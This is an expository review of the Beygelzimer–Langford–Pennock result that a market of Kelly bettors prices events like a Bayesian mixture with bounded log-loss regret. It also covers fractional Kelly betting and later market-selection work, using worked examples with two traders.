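# Prediction markets of Kelly bettors: the learning result of Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock

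## Before 2011: the Kelly rule, market prices and learning from expert forecasts

A prediction market is a market in contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Traders have bought and sold such contracts on presidential elections, football games and the fall of Saddam Hussein. People who watch these markets usually read the price as a probability, so if a contract on a candidate's victory costs 55 cents, they put the candidate's chance at 55%. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) asked how good a forecast that price is. They assumed that every trader sizes bets by a formula called the Kelly rule, and compared the market price with the best trader's forecasts over a long sequence of events. They found that the price forecasts almost as well as that trader, whatever the outcomes. Alina Beygelzimer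 worked at IBM Research, and John Langford and David Pennock at Yahoo! Research. Pennock had by then spent some fifteen years studying markets as a way of combining opinions.

Comparison with the best trader is a harder test than the usual one in research on the "wisdom of crowds", which mostly shows that an average of many forecasts beats most of the people who made them. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock give the example of ProbabilitySports, an online contest in which players give probabilities for American football games. A player who gives probability p to a win scores 100 − 400(p − y)² points, where y is 1 if the team wins and 0 if it loses, so anyone who always answers 50% scores zero. In 2004 the mean season score among 2,231 players was −944. The plain average of all the players' probabilities, entered as an extra player, scored 3,371. Reeves and Pennock, in *How and When to Listen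 to the Crowd*, counted six players who did better, so the average beat 99.7% of participants.

Six players did beat it, though. Dani, Madani and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Comparison of Algorithms for Aggregating Expert Predictions*, studied five seasons of the same contest and found that the top player outscored the plain average in every one. But nobody knows before a season who the top player will be, and a good season may be partly luck. When they kept only the hundred or so people who had played for several years running, the average beat the top scorer in two of three multi-year periods. A method that came close to the best forecaster without picking that forecaster in advance would therefore be useful.

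### The contract and the Kelly stake

A buyer at market price p_m gains 1 − p_m if the event happens and loses p_m if it doesn't, so buying breaks even on average when the probability of the event is exactly p_m. Someone who believes in a higher probability p should buy. Someone who believes in a lower one should bet against the event, which amounts to paying 1 − p_m for a contract that pays $1 if the event doesn't happen. Comparing p with p_m determines which side to bet on, but not how much to stake.

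Suppose the price is 0.40 and a trader with $100 correctly believes the probability is 0.60. Each dollar staked returns $1.50 on average, so staking the whole $100 maximises expected profit, but it also has a 40% chance of losing everything. A trader who stakes everything on ten such bets in a row has money left only if all ten win, which has probability 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. Expected final wealth is still close to $5,800, but all of it comes from that 0.6% chance.

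In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed that a bettor should maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. Each bet multiplies the bettor's wealth by some factor, and logarithms turn the product of these factors into a sum, so following Kelly's rule maximises the expected rate of compound growth. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a Kelly bettor never makes a bet that could lose everything.

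The formula takes a few lines to derive. Suppose the trader spends a fraction f of wealth w on contracts at price p_m. That buys fw/p_m contracts. If the event happens, wealth becomes w(1 + f(1 − p_m)/p_m), and if it does not, wealth becomes w(1 − f). Apart from the constant ln w, the quantity to maximise is

p ln(1 + f(1 − p_m)/p_m) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives

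p(1 − p_m)/(p_m + f(1 − p_m)) = (1 − p)/(1 − f).

Multiply out, and the terms in f collect into f(1 − p_m), leaving p − p_m on the other side. So the stake when buying is

f = (p − p_m)/(1 − p_m).

For a bet against the event, 1 − p replaces p and 1 − p_m replaces p_m, so the stake becomes (p_m − p)/p_m. In the example the trader stakes 0.20/0.60, a third of wealth, and ends the round with $150 or $66.67. Over repeated rounds, wealth grows at a compound rate of about 8.4% a round. This is far below the 50% expected profit of the reckless strategy, but the trader never loses everything.

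Later mathematicians, including Leo Breiman in 1961, strengthened the case for the Kelly rule. Beygelzimer and colleagues restate the classical result that, over a long enough run of bets, a Kelly bettor ends up richer than an otherwise identical bettor using another rule, with probability 1. The result assumes that p is correct. A trader who overestimates an event's probability stakes too much on it, and partly for this reason many bettors use fractional Kelly, staking only a fixed share of the Kelly amount. The economist Paul Samuelson objected that fast long-run growth is only one thing a person may want from money, and that someone who minds losses more has no reason to bet this way.

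Economists describe the same behaviour as logarithmic utility, meaning that a trader maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Log-utility traders and Kelly bettors make identical bets, so anything economists had proved about the former also holds for the latter.

### Whose belief is the price?

Researchers had already worked out how prices form in a single round of Kelly betting. The number of contracts a trader wants is the Kelly stake divided by the price of a contract. For a trader with wealth w who believes an event has probability p, when the market price is p_m, this is w(p − p_m)/(p_m(1 − p_m)), where a negative number means a bet against the event. Demand is proportional to wealth and linear in belief, so the price at which purchases match sales is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. Mark Rubinstein had an early version of this result for securities markets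 in 1974. Pennock's 1999 thesis at the University of Michigan, *Aggregating Probabilistic Beliefs*, treated equilibrium prices as consensus beliefs. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, derived the weighted average for $1 contracts and added that it equals the unweighted average if rich and poor traders hold the same spread of opinions.

Change the traders' attitude to risk and the average changes too. Consider two traders with equal wealth, one who believes 0.9 and one who believes 0.5. With log utility the price is 0.70. Pennock and Wellman (1997), in *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market*, solved the case of constant risk aversion, where a trader's appetite for a given gamble is the same at every level of wealth. The price is then a weighted geometric mean of the beliefs, rescaled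 so that the probabilities of the event and its opposite add up to one:

p_m = ∏ p_i^α_i / (∏ p_i^α_i + ∏ (1 − p_i)^α_i).

The weights α_i sum to one, and less risk-averse traders have larger weights. For two equally risk-averse traders with the beliefs above, the price is 0.75. Chakraborty and Das (2015), in *Market Scoring Rules Act As Opinion Pools For Risk-Averse Agents*, credit Pennock's thesis with deriving both kinds of average as special cases of one securities market model.

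The source of the weights matters more than the gap between 0.70 and 0.75. Under constant risk aversion, a trader's weight depends on their tolerance for risk, so a trader who has lost every bet still influences the price as much as before. Under log utility, the weight is the trader's wealth, so each lost bet reduces their influence.

Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, questioned whether economists had any theoretical basis for reading prices as probabilities. He considered traders who care only about expected profit, not risk, and who put their whole fixed budget on whichever side they think is underpriced. At a price of $0.33, a dollar bet on the event buys twice as many contracts as a dollar bet against it. If budgets are unrelated to beliefs, supply and demand match only when two thirds of the traders bet against the event. In general, the price equals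 the fraction of traders who think the event's probability is higher than the price.

The mean belief can therefore lie anywhere between p_m² and 2p_m − p_m². It is near the lower bound when a share p_m of the traders believe in a probability barely above the price and everyone else believes in zero, and near the upper bound when a share p_m are certain of the event and the rest believe in a probability just below the price. Manski applied this to a contract on Saddam Hussein's removal from power, which traded at 0.75 in October 2002. On his assumptions, three quarters of the traders thought the event more than 75% likely, but their mean belief could have been as low as 0.56 or as high as 0.94. The two traders who believe 0.9 and 0.5 would set a price of 0.50 if they were risk-neutral and had equal budgets, and the price would stay there if the more confident one came down to 0.6. Edmund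 Eisenberg and David Gale noticed this in racetrack betting in 1959 and, according to Pennock and Wellman, called it pathological.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz wrote their paper as a reply to Manski. They computed prices for a range of attitudes to risk and found that, when beliefs are spread evenly over ten percentage points, price and mean belief typically differ by a point or less. The gap is wider when opinions vary more or the price is near $0 or $1, and it is consistently largest for the risk-neutral traders in Manski's model. They also fitted their models to data from the eve of the 2004 US election, when a contract on George W. Bush's victory cost $0.55 and polls showed 62% of the public expecting him to win. Every combination of risk attitude and belief distribution they fitted implied a mean belief between 0.54 and 0.59.

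This is a reasonable answer to the practical worry, but it does not show that real traders have log utility. When Wolfers and Zitzewitz matched football prices to the beliefs of contest players, a risk aversion of 5 fit best, where log utility is 1. Stock-option prices and survey answers suggested a value of 1 or 2. The theory that follows assumes that traders bet by the Kelly rule, and there is some evidence that prices would not be drastically different if they didn't.

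None of this makes the price accurate. A weighted average of beliefs can be a poor forecast if bettors with inaccurate beliefs hold most of the money. The best tools for studying whether better forecasters tend to end up with the money over many rounds came from research on learning from expert forecasts, which did not require markets.

### Learning from expert forecasts

Machine learning researchers call this problem prediction with expert advice. Before each of a series of events, several experts, who may be people or programs, announce probabilities. A forecaster combines them into one probability and then sees the outcome. The theory makes no assumption about what produces the outcomes, so it even allows an adversary to choose them after reading the forecasts.

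Log loss measures a forecaster's error as ln(1/p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what then happened. If an event happens, the loss is 0.11 for a forecast of 0.9, 0.69 for a forecast of 0.5, 2.30 for a forecast of 0.1, and infinite for a forecast of zero. Total log loss is the sum over all events. Since adding logarithms multiplies the numbers inside them, the total is low exactly when the forecaster gave a high probability to the whole sequence of outcomes.

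No forecaster can keep total loss low when an adversary or a fair coin determines the outcomes. The theory therefore uses regret, which is the forecaster's total loss minus that of a chosen expert, usually the one who turns out best in hindsight. Small regret doesn't guarantee good forecasts, because if every expert forecasts badly, a forecaster can match the best of them and still forecast badly.

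The Bayesian mixture is a simple method with small regret for log loss. It treats each expert as a hypothesis about the world and gives hypothesis i an initial probability v_i, with the v_i summing to one. Its forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probabilities, Σ v_i p_i. Once the outcome is known, the method applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies each v_i by the probability expert i gave to the outcome, then divides by the mixture's probability for that outcome so that the v_i again sum to one.

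Suppose two experts start with equal weight and give an event probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The mixture forecasts 0.70. If the event happens, the first expert's weight rises to 0.5 × 0.9/0.70, about 0.64, and if both repeat their forecasts the mixture rises to 0.76. If the event does not happen, the weight of the first, more confident expert falls by much more than it would have risen, to 0.5 × 0.1/0.30, about 0.17, and the next forecast is 0.57.

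The mixture's probability for a whole sequence is the weighted average of the experts' probabilities for it, so it is at least v_i times expert i's. The mixture's total log loss therefore never exceeds expert i's by more than ln(1/v_i). With 2,231 experts of equal initial weight, the number of players ProbabilitySports had in 2004, this limit is 7.7, however many games they forecast. That averages 0.03 a game over a season of 250 games, and 0.003 a game over ten such seasons.

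Other measures of error need other algorithms. The best-known family, which Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues published in 1997 in *How to Use Expert Advice*, also shrinks experts' weights multiplicatively after mistakes, at a rate set by a parameter β between 0 and 1. Dani and colleagues state that the algorithm's loss is at most (ln N + L ln(1/β))/(2 ln(2/(1 + β))), where N is the number of experts and L is the best expert's loss. At β = 0.5, this bound is about 1.2L + 1.7 ln N. The mixture's bound under log loss is simpler because it doesn't multiply L by a factor.

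A worst-case guarantee does little to ensure good performance in an ordinary year. Dani and colleagues found that no version of the experts algorithm beat the plain average in every season of the football data. Bold players who did well in the early games gained heavy weights and then made the combined forecast less accurate.

The two literatures resemble each other. When two equally rich log-utility traders believe 0.9 and 0.5, the market price is 0.70, which is also the first forecast of an equally weighted mixture of two such experts. Whether the price and the mixture stay equal depends on how settled bets change the traders' wealth, and the pricing results above cover only one round. Several people had come close to extending them to later rounds. Pennock's thesis abstract mentioned circumstances in which price changes "can be viewed as the Bayesian updates of an individual". Wolfers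 and Zitzewitz remarked that a wealth-weighted price might forecast better than a plain mean if accurate traders grow richer, but they did not develop the idea.

Dani and colleagues, including Pennock, simulated such a market. Their traders had log utility and carried their winnings from game to game, and each moved halfway towards the market price before settling on a final belief. The resulting price beat the plain average in two of five seasons. The researchers called the simulation a variant of the experts algorithm but said it had no worst-case guarantee, because a trader who is certain stakes everything. An adversary could bankrupt one such trader in the first round and then make that trader's forecasts the only good ones.

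The objection holds for the quadratic score they were using, but not for log loss. A bankrupt trader has given probability zero to something that happened, so the trader's log loss is already infinite and the trader can never be the best in hindsight. Work on prediction markets still lacked a proof that, over a sequence of markets in which wealth carries over, the price's log loss stays close to the best trader's.

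## 2011 to 2012: why a market of Kelly bettors learns by Bayes' rule

Beygelzimer and colleagues first presented the missing proof in December 2011 at the *2nd Workshop on Computational Social Science and the Wisdom of Crowds*, held in Sierra Nevada, Spain, as part of NIPS, a large machine learning conference. The workshop limited papers to four pages plus references and allowed authors to publish the same work elsewhere. Beygelzimer and colleagues put a fuller version online in January 2012 and published a two-page abstract that June at AAMAS, a conference on software agents held in Valencia. The proofs are essentially the same in all three.

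Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock credited the pricing formula to Rubinstein and others, and called the regret bound a well-known theorem. Their contribution was to connect the two by working out how a settled Kelly bet changes each trader's wealth. Few people had studied both subjects together. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, still found that economists studying learning in asset markets and computer scientists studying regret rarely cited each other.

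### The assumptions

The model is a series of rounds, each with one event. Every trader starts with a positive share w_i of the money, and the shares sum to one. In each round, trader i has a belief p_i and bets by the Kelly rule. An auctioneer finds the price at which purchases match bets against the event, takes no fee and covers no losses. Once the outcome is known, all contracts settle and the traders carry their wealth into the next round. Nobody adds or withdraws money. Beliefs can change in any way between rounds, and the events need not be related.

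Traders in the model also ignore two things that real traders might consider. First, they take the price as given, even though their own orders help to set it. Easley and colleagues point out that this assumption is standard among both economists and computer scientists who study this kind of market. Second, they do not treat the price as evidence, so a trader who believes the probability is 0.8 and sees a price of 0.6 doesn't consider what the other traders might know.

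As an example of the model, suppose a market has two traders, Ann and Ben, who start with 50 cents each, for a total of $1. In every round, Ann believes the event has probability 0.8 and Ben believes it has probability 0.4.

### The price is a wealth-weighted average

Trader i's demand at price p_m is w_i(p_i − p_m)/(p_m(1 − p_m)) contracts, as before, and the market clears when these quantities sum to zero. The denominator is the same for everyone, so the condition is

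Σ w_i(p_i − p_m) = 0.

Since the shares sum to one, this gives p_m = Σ w_i p_i. Only this price clears the market, because at a higher price traders want to sell more contracts than others want to buy, and at a lower price they want to buy more than others want to sell.

The price for Ann and Ben is 0.60. Ann's Kelly stake is (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6), or half her money, so she spends 25 cents on 0.417 contracts at 60 cents each. Ben stakes a third of his money, 16.7 cents, on the opposite contract, which costs 40 cents, so he also gets 0.417 contracts. Together they pay 41.7 cents, which is what the winner collects. Beygelzimer and colleagues use this balance between money paid in and money paid out in their first proof of the formula, and the demand equation above in their second.

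The formula applies only when traders start each round with no open bets. Beuoy (2026), in *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation*, derived a more general formula for the price when traders already hold bets, which reduces to the wealth-weighted average when they hold none.

### Settled bets move wealth by Bayes' rule

A trader who buys spends the fraction f = (p_i − p_m)/(1 − p_m) of their wealth. If the event does not happen, they keep 1 − f of it, which simplifies to (1 − p_i)/(1 − p_m). If it does happen, each dollar staked returns 1/p_m dollars, and wealth changes by the factor

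1 + f(1 − p_m)/p_m = 1 + (p_i − p_m)/p_m = p_i/p_m.

A trader who bets against the event stakes (p_m − p_i)/p_m. If the event happens they lose the stake and keep p_i/p_m of their wealth. If it doesn't, their wealth changes by the factor 1 + (p_m − p_i)/(1 − p_m), which is again (1 − p_i)/(1 − p_m). So the same two factors apply to everyone:

- if the event happens, w_i becomes w_i p_i/p_m;
- if it does not happen, w_i becomes w_i(1 − p_i)/(1 − p_m).

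A simpler way to see why is to suppose that Ann ignores the price and divides all her money according to her beliefs, spending 80% of it on the event and 20% on its opposite. Her 40 cents buys 0.667 contracts on the event, and her 10 cents buys 0.25 contracts against it. A pair of opposite contracts always pays $1, so the 0.25 pairs are worth 25 cents in cash. That leaves her with 25 cents and 0.417 contracts on the event, which is exactly her Kelly position. As Beuoy notes, John Kelly's original paper showed that when the odds are fair, the best strategy is to divide one's money in proportion to one's own probabilities, whatever those odds are. The trader's payoff is then the money placed on the actual outcome divided by that outcome's price.

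If a Bayesian takes w_i, trader i's share of the money, as the prior probability that trader i's forecasts are the right ones, the Bayesian's forecast is the market price. After a "yes", the posterior probability is w_i p_i/p_m, which is also trader i's new share of the money. The two are also equal when the event doesn't happen. The price therefore changes as if a single Bayesian were learning whether to believe Ann or Ben, even though neither of them ever changes their mind.

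Suppose the event happens in the first round and does not happen in the second.

| Round | Price | Event happens? | Ann's share afterwards | Ben's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | Yes | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.667 | No | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.560 | | | |

The shares after two rounds would be the same if the "no" had come first, because each trader's wealth depends only on the product of the probabilities they gave the outcomes.

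Other betting rules can give the same first price without Bayesian learning. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) uses a linear rule, in which a trader's order is proportional to the gap between belief and price. The price is again a weighted average of beliefs, though the paper calls this a benchmark and not something that holds in every market. If the constant of proportionality is each trader's wealth, Ann and Ben still set a price of 0.60, but they trade only 0.1 contracts. After a "yes", Ann has 54% of the money, compared with 67% under Kelly betting, and the next price is 0.616 instead of 0.667. Bayesian learning therefore requires stakes of the right size as well as a weighted-average price.

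Beygelzimer and colleagues say that a market following Bayes' rule makes the best use of past outcomes, provided that the world was drawn from the prior. This means that each trader's initial share of the money was the probability that this trader was right. We have no reason to expect that of a real market, where people may be rich because of an inheritance or a lucky year. The regret bound doesn't need this assumption.

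### The regret bound

In each round, trader i's wealth changes by the probability they gave to the actual outcome, divided by the probability the price gave to it. Multiply these factors over T rounds. The numerators multiply to the trader's probability for the whole sequence of outcomes, which is e^(−L_i), where L_i is the trader's total log loss. The denominators multiply to e^(−L), where L is the market's. Trader i's final share is therefore

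w_i e^(L − L_i).

No trader can own more than all the money in the market, so this is at most 1. Taking logarithms gives

L ≤ L_i + ln(1/w_i),

where w_i is the share trader i started with.

This is the Bayesian mixture's limit with wealth shares in place of initial probabilities, and it too holds when an adversary picks the outcomes.

In the two rounds above, the market gave the outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.333, for a loss of 1.609. Ben gave them 0.4 and 0.6 and lost 1.427, while Ann lost 1.833. The market's regret is therefore 0.182, below the bound of ln 2, or 0.693. The regret also follows exactly from the expression for final wealth, as the logarithm of the growth in Ben's share, ln(0.6/0.5). The regret would reach 0.693 only if Ben ended up with all the wealth.

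Two rounds are too few for the learning to help. The market lost more than a price fixed at 0.60 would have, because the money that moved to Ann after the first round made the second forecast worse. The fixed price would have lost 1.427, the same as Ben. Over 100 rounds in which the event happens 40 times, in any order, Ben loses 67.3, the market 68.0 and the fixed price 75.4.

With 100 equally rich traders, the market's total regret is at most ln 100, or 4.6, however many rounds they play. The bound is looser for a good forecaster who starts out poor, since money takes time to reach them, but it grows slowly as their starting share shrinks. For a trader who starts with a ten-thousandth of the money, the bound is 9.2.

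Reid, Frongillo and Williamson (2014), in *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating*, call regret constant when its bound does not depend on the number of rounds. They restate a theorem of Vladimir Vovk's on which measures of error allow constant regret, and log loss is one of them. But if the learner's loss is the weighted average of the experts' losses, instead of the loss of an averaged forecast, worst-case regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, as de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013) explain in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*.

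For log loss, no method can improve on the ln N bound for N equal traders in general. Suppose eight traders are each certain of a different sequence of three outcomes. Any forecaster must give at least one of the eight sequences a probability of 1/8 or less. If that sequence occurs, the forecaster loses at least ln 8, while the trader who was certain of it loses nothing. This is a good reason to accept that the market's learning is optimal in the worst case.

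The proof also uses the Kelly rule only for trader i, although the paper assumes that every trader follows it. The other traders can bet however they like, provided that nobody owes more than they have and the total amount of money stays the same. One Kelly bettor with a tenth of the money therefore keeps the market's log loss within 2.3 of that bettor's own. The guarantee doesn't extend to traders who don't follow the Kelly rule. An excellent forecaster who bets badly may go broke, and the market price may then be much less accurate than that person's forecasts.

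The fixed total matters more. A trader who tops up their account after losing regains influence lost through betting, and fees drain money from the market. But Easley and colleagues show that if all traders withdraw and spend the same fraction of their wealth every round, their relative wealth changes just as it would if nobody spent anything.

### The market never beats its best trader

Beygelzimer and colleagues stop at an upper bound, but an exact formula for L follows from their equations. If every trader uses the Kelly rule, the final shares w_i e^(L − L_i) must sum to one. Dividing by e^L and taking logarithms gives

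L = −ln Σ w_i e^(−L_i).

For Ann and Ben this is −ln(0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24) = −ln 0.20, or 1.609, as before. De Rooij and colleagues study the same expression, which they call "mix loss". They prove that it is at least the best expert's loss and at most ln K more, for K experts with equal initial weights and the settings that correspond to Bayes' rule.

The market price can never have a lower total log loss than the trader who turns out best. The market's probability for the whole sequence, like the mixture's, is an average of the traders' probabilities, and an average can't exceed its largest member.

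A plain average of the bettors' beliefs can do better than every one of them. Suppose the event happens in 60 of 100 rounds. Ann's total log loss is 77.8 and Ben's is 75.4, but a price fixed at their average belief of 0.60 loses only 67.3, because their errors cancel. The market loses 76.0, because as money moves to Ben, the price moves away from 0.60, which matches how often the event happened. A market of Kelly bettors protects against a crowd that is mostly wrong, but it can't do better than its best bettor.

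### A simulation with 100 traders

Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors with equal initial wealth. Each trader had a fixed belief about the probability of an event, drawn at random between 0 and 1. They bet on the event for 150 rounds without knowing that its true probability was 0.5 in each round. The price stayed very close to the fraction of rounds so far in which the event had happened.

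After 15 rounds the event had happened 10 times, and the richest traders had beliefs near two thirds. Wealth plotted against belief followed a Beta(11, 6) curve almost perfectly. A Bayesian who started with every probability equally likely would have this distribution after seeing 10 successes and 5 failures. In a run reported in the 2011 version, the event happened 3 times in 15 rounds, and wealth peaked near a belief of 0.2.

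The fit follows from the algebra, so it is not independent evidence. After 10 successes and 5 failures, a trader with fixed belief p has wealth proportional to p^10(1 − p)^5, which is the formula for the Beta(11, 6) curve apart from a constant. With many traders spread evenly over all beliefs, the price after k successes in n rounds is close to (k + 1)/(n + 2). Here that is 11/17, or 0.65, and the observed frequency is 0.67. The two differ by at most 1/(n + 2), which is less than one percentage point after 150 rounds.

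The curve also shows how much luck matters early on. After those 15 rounds, a trader who believed the probability was two thirds was about 2.3 times as rich as one who believed it was 0.5, the correct value. A Bayesian with the same information would also have favored two thirds over 0.5.

The researchers also reported that when only some traders use the Kelly rule, wealth still moves among those traders by Bayes' rule. This also follows from the update. A "yes" outcome multiplies the ratio of two Kelly bettors' wealth by p_i/p_j at any price, because the price cancels.

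### Is there a "price of anarchy"?

Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude in the workshop paper and the full version, but not in the AAMAS abstract, that well-run prediction markets have no "price of anarchy". In game theory, this term means how much worse outcomes are when people act selfishly than when a planner coordinates them. In traffic, the usual example, drivers who each choose their own fastest route can make the average journey longer.

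The remark is well supported within the model. A planner who knew every trader's beliefs and combined them as a Bayesian mixture, weighted by initial wealth shares, would publish the same prices as the market. The market's forecast is therefore as good as this planner's, even though the traders care only about their own money. But a planner could sometimes do better than a Bayesian mixture, as the example with 60 successes shows.

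Price-taking is a bigger problem for the remark, because research on the price of anarchy normally lets people take account of their own effect on the outcome. Ann has half the money in her market, so she would surely notice that her orders move the price. If Ben bets as before but Ann allows for her effect on the price, she does best by ordering 0.29 contracts instead of 0.417, which lowers the price to about 0.545. By her own beliefs, her wealth then grows at 11.8% a round instead of 9.6%. The price is no longer the wealth-weighted average, and her wealth no longer follows Bayes' rule. This would hardly matter in a market with thousands of small traders, but many prediction markets are thin, and a few large accounts can dominate them.

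The assumption that traders learn nothing from the price is just as strong. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock acknowledge in the full paper that a rational trader facing rational opponents should stake nothing on a private opinion, since the price is at least as informative as any one trader's belief. If everyone reasoned this way, nobody would bet and no wealth would move, so the market could not learn in the way the proof describes. They reply that people do disagree and trade, and that a trader is still often wise to give the market price substantial weight.

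## 2012 to 2020: smaller bets, and whether the price reaches the truth

A trader who respects the market price can act on that respect by betting less. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that a fractional Kelly bettor, who stakes a share λ of the Kelly amount, makes the same bets as a full Kelly bettor with a different belief,

p′ = λp + (1 − λ)p_m.

Since p′ − p_m equals λ(p − p_m), the stake shrinks by the factor λ. On this reading, λ measures how much a trader trusts their own belief compared with the market's, though gamblers usually defend fractional Kelly as a precaution. A trader with λ = 1 ignores the price, and one with λ = 0 accepts it and doesn't bet.

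In Bayesian terms, λ can be read as the share of the total evidence that a trader thinks is their own. If the trader's belief rests on t independent observations and they think the price reflects t′ others, the right weight on their own belief is t/(t + t′). A half-Kelly bettor therefore treats the price as reflecting as much evidence as their own belief, and a bettor with λ = 0.01 treats it as reflecting 99 times as much.

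A fractional bettor with wealth w places the same orders as a full Kelly bettor with wealth λw, so the price becomes

p_m = Σ λ_i w_i p_i / Σ λ_i w_i.

If Ann (belief 0.8) bets full Kelly and Ben (belief 0.4) bets half Kelly, with 50 cents each, the price is 0.667, compared with 0.60 if both bet full Kelly. More confident traders have more influence on the price, whether or not their beliefs are more accurate. When everyone bets the same fraction λ of full Kelly, λ cancels out of the price formula and the price is again the wealth-weighted average belief, but wealth moves between traders more slowly. A "yes" multiplies trader i's wealth by 1 − λ_i + λ_i p_i/p_m, so a trader can lose at most a share λ_i of their money in one round.

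### A price with a short memory

Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated their simulation of 100 traders over 150 rounds with λ = 0.2 for everyone. The observed frequency of the event approached its true probability of 0.5, but the price kept swinging. The price closely followed a discounted frequency, in which each outcome counts 0.96 times as much as the one after it, so an outcome loses half its weight in 17 rounds. The researchers tuned the 0.96 by hand.

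The wealth update explains roughly why it fits. Write y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it doesn't. When all traders use the same λ, the next price is

p_m + k(y − p_m), with k = λV/(p_m(1 − p_m)),

where V is the variance of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. A discounted frequency with factor 0.96 soon moves in the same way, with k fixed at 0.04. Under full Kelly betting, wealth gathers around one belief, so V and k shrink as the rounds go by. Under fractional Kelly it stays more spread out. At a price of 0.5, k = 0.04 requires beliefs with a standard deviation of 0.22, compared with about 0.29 at the start of the simulation, when everyone was equally rich. But V does change over time, so no single discount factor can fit exactly.

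### Choosing λ

Beygelzimer and colleagues also suggested that traders learn λ from experience. A trader treats their own belief and the market price as two experts, and updates λ, the weight on their own belief, by Bayes' rule. If Ann starts at λ = 0.5 with a belief of 0.80 and the price is 0.60, her blended belief is 0.70. After a "yes" her λ rises to 0.5 × 0.8/0.7, or 0.57, and after a "no" it falls to 0.5 × 0.2/0.3, or 0.33.

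A trader who starts with λ at 0.5 can lose at most half their wealth, provided that their own bets don't move the price. The rule is equivalent to setting aside half the money and betting the other half by full Kelly, with λ as the share of total wealth that isn't set aside. That share of the money grows at the full Kelly rate, so the trader also ends with at least half of what full Kelly betting would have produced.

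The argument that rational traders should stake nothing on a private opinion amounts to setting λ = 0, and draws on a "no-trade theorem" that Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in 1982. Roughly, if people start from the same prior beliefs and everyone knows that everyone else is rational, private information gives them no reason to bet with one another. A buyer would take any offer to sell as a sign that the seller had bad news. If every trader set λ to zero, the price formula would give zero divided by zero, and any price would clear the market. If people trade anyway, the learning rule reduces their λ when their forecasts turn out worse than the price.

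### A weaker guarantee and a better forecast

The 2012 paper does not extend its regret bound to fractional Kelly, but the extension follows in two lines. A trader with constant λ_i bets like a full Kelly bettor with belief p′, so the original bound applies to the log loss L′_i of the blended forecasts. Log loss is convex, which means that a blend's loss is at most the blend of the losses. Hence

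L ≤ L′_i + ln(1/w_i) ≤ λ_i L_i + (1 − λ_i)L + ln(1/w_i),

and collecting the terms in L gives

L ≤ L_i + ln(1/w_i)/λ_i.

With 100 equally rich traders and λ = 0.2, the bound on total regret rises from 4.6 to 23. In *Soft-Bayes*, Orseau, Lattimore and Legg (2019) proved the same bound by the same step for a forecasting algorithm whose weights change exactly as wealth does in a market where everyone uses the same λ.

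The guarantee is weaker, but the price can now have a lower total log loss than every trader, which is impossible when everyone bets full Kelly. In the earlier example of 60 successes in 100 rounds, a very small λ would keep the price close to 0.60, and its total log loss would be about 67.3, well below Ann's or Ben's.

Orseau and colleagues turned this into a general guarantee. If λ is set to suit the number of rounds T, the algorithm's total log loss exceeds that of the best fixed weighted average of N forecasters by at most 2√(TN ln N) + ln N, even if an adversary picks the outcomes. For two forecasters and 10,000 rounds, the excess is at most about 236, or 0.024 a round, and the required λ is about 0.006. Ordinary Bayesian updating has no such guarantee, because it may put nearly all the weight on one forecaster when a mixture would do better.

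### Full Kelly betting leaves one trader

None of these bounds involves a true probability. Economists who study market selection usually assume there is one and ask whether trading moves wealth towards the people who know it. In the early 1950s, Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued that competition would eliminate those who were wrong.

*Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Kets, Pennock and colleagues, 2014) studied this question in repeated prediction markets. In its model, the event has the same true probability π in every round, and traders never change their beliefs. The paper proved that if everyone bets full Kelly, the trader with the lowest expected log loss ends up with all the money, and the price converges to that trader's belief.

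Suppose that π is 0.6 and two traders believe 0.3 and 0.8. If the event happens in 60 of 100 rounds, the ratio of the second trader's wealth to the first's rises more than 6,000-fold. The price therefore approaches 0.8, and further rounds don't correct the error. In the 2012 simulation, the price did approach the truth because there were 100 beliefs spread between 0 and 1, so at least one was nearly right.

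Kets and colleagues then simulated smaller bets. They ran each market for 100,000 rounds, averaged the last 10,000, and repeated this 1,000 times. At λ = 0.01, both traders kept some of the money and the average price was 0.60. They conjectured that as λ approaches zero, the trader who believes 0.3 holds 40% of the wealth on average and the other holds 60%, the shares that make the price correct. In their view, the market needs the less accurate trader to reach that price. Strongly risk-averse traders who didn't use the Kelly rule produced the same pattern.

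### When both traders survive

Bottazzi and Giachini (2016), in *Far from the Madding Crowd*, replaced much of the simulation with proof. They analyze the case where one trader has almost all the money, so the price nearly equals that trader's belief. If the poorer trader's blended belief p′ is then more accurate than the price, that trader recovers.

Take a true probability of 0.5 and beliefs of 0.3 and 0.8. When the first trader is rich, the price is near 0.3 and the second trader's blended belief is near 0.3 + 0.5λ_2. This is closer to 0.5 than 0.3 is, provided that it stays below 0.7, so the second trader recovers if λ_2 is less than 0.8. When the second trader is rich, the price is near 0.8 and the first trader's blended belief lies between 0.3 and 0.8. That is closer to the truth than 0.8 for any λ_1, so the first trader always recovers. Both therefore survive if λ_2 is below 0.8, and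 above that the first trader takes everything. (Comparing distances works here because log loss is symmetric around a true probability of 0.5. In general one has to compare expected log loss.)

If both beliefs are on the same side of the truth, the trader whose belief is closer to it wins, whatever the values of λ. If both traders survive, the price never converges, but comes arbitrarily close to both 0.3 and 0.8 infinitely often.

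### How far the average price is from the truth

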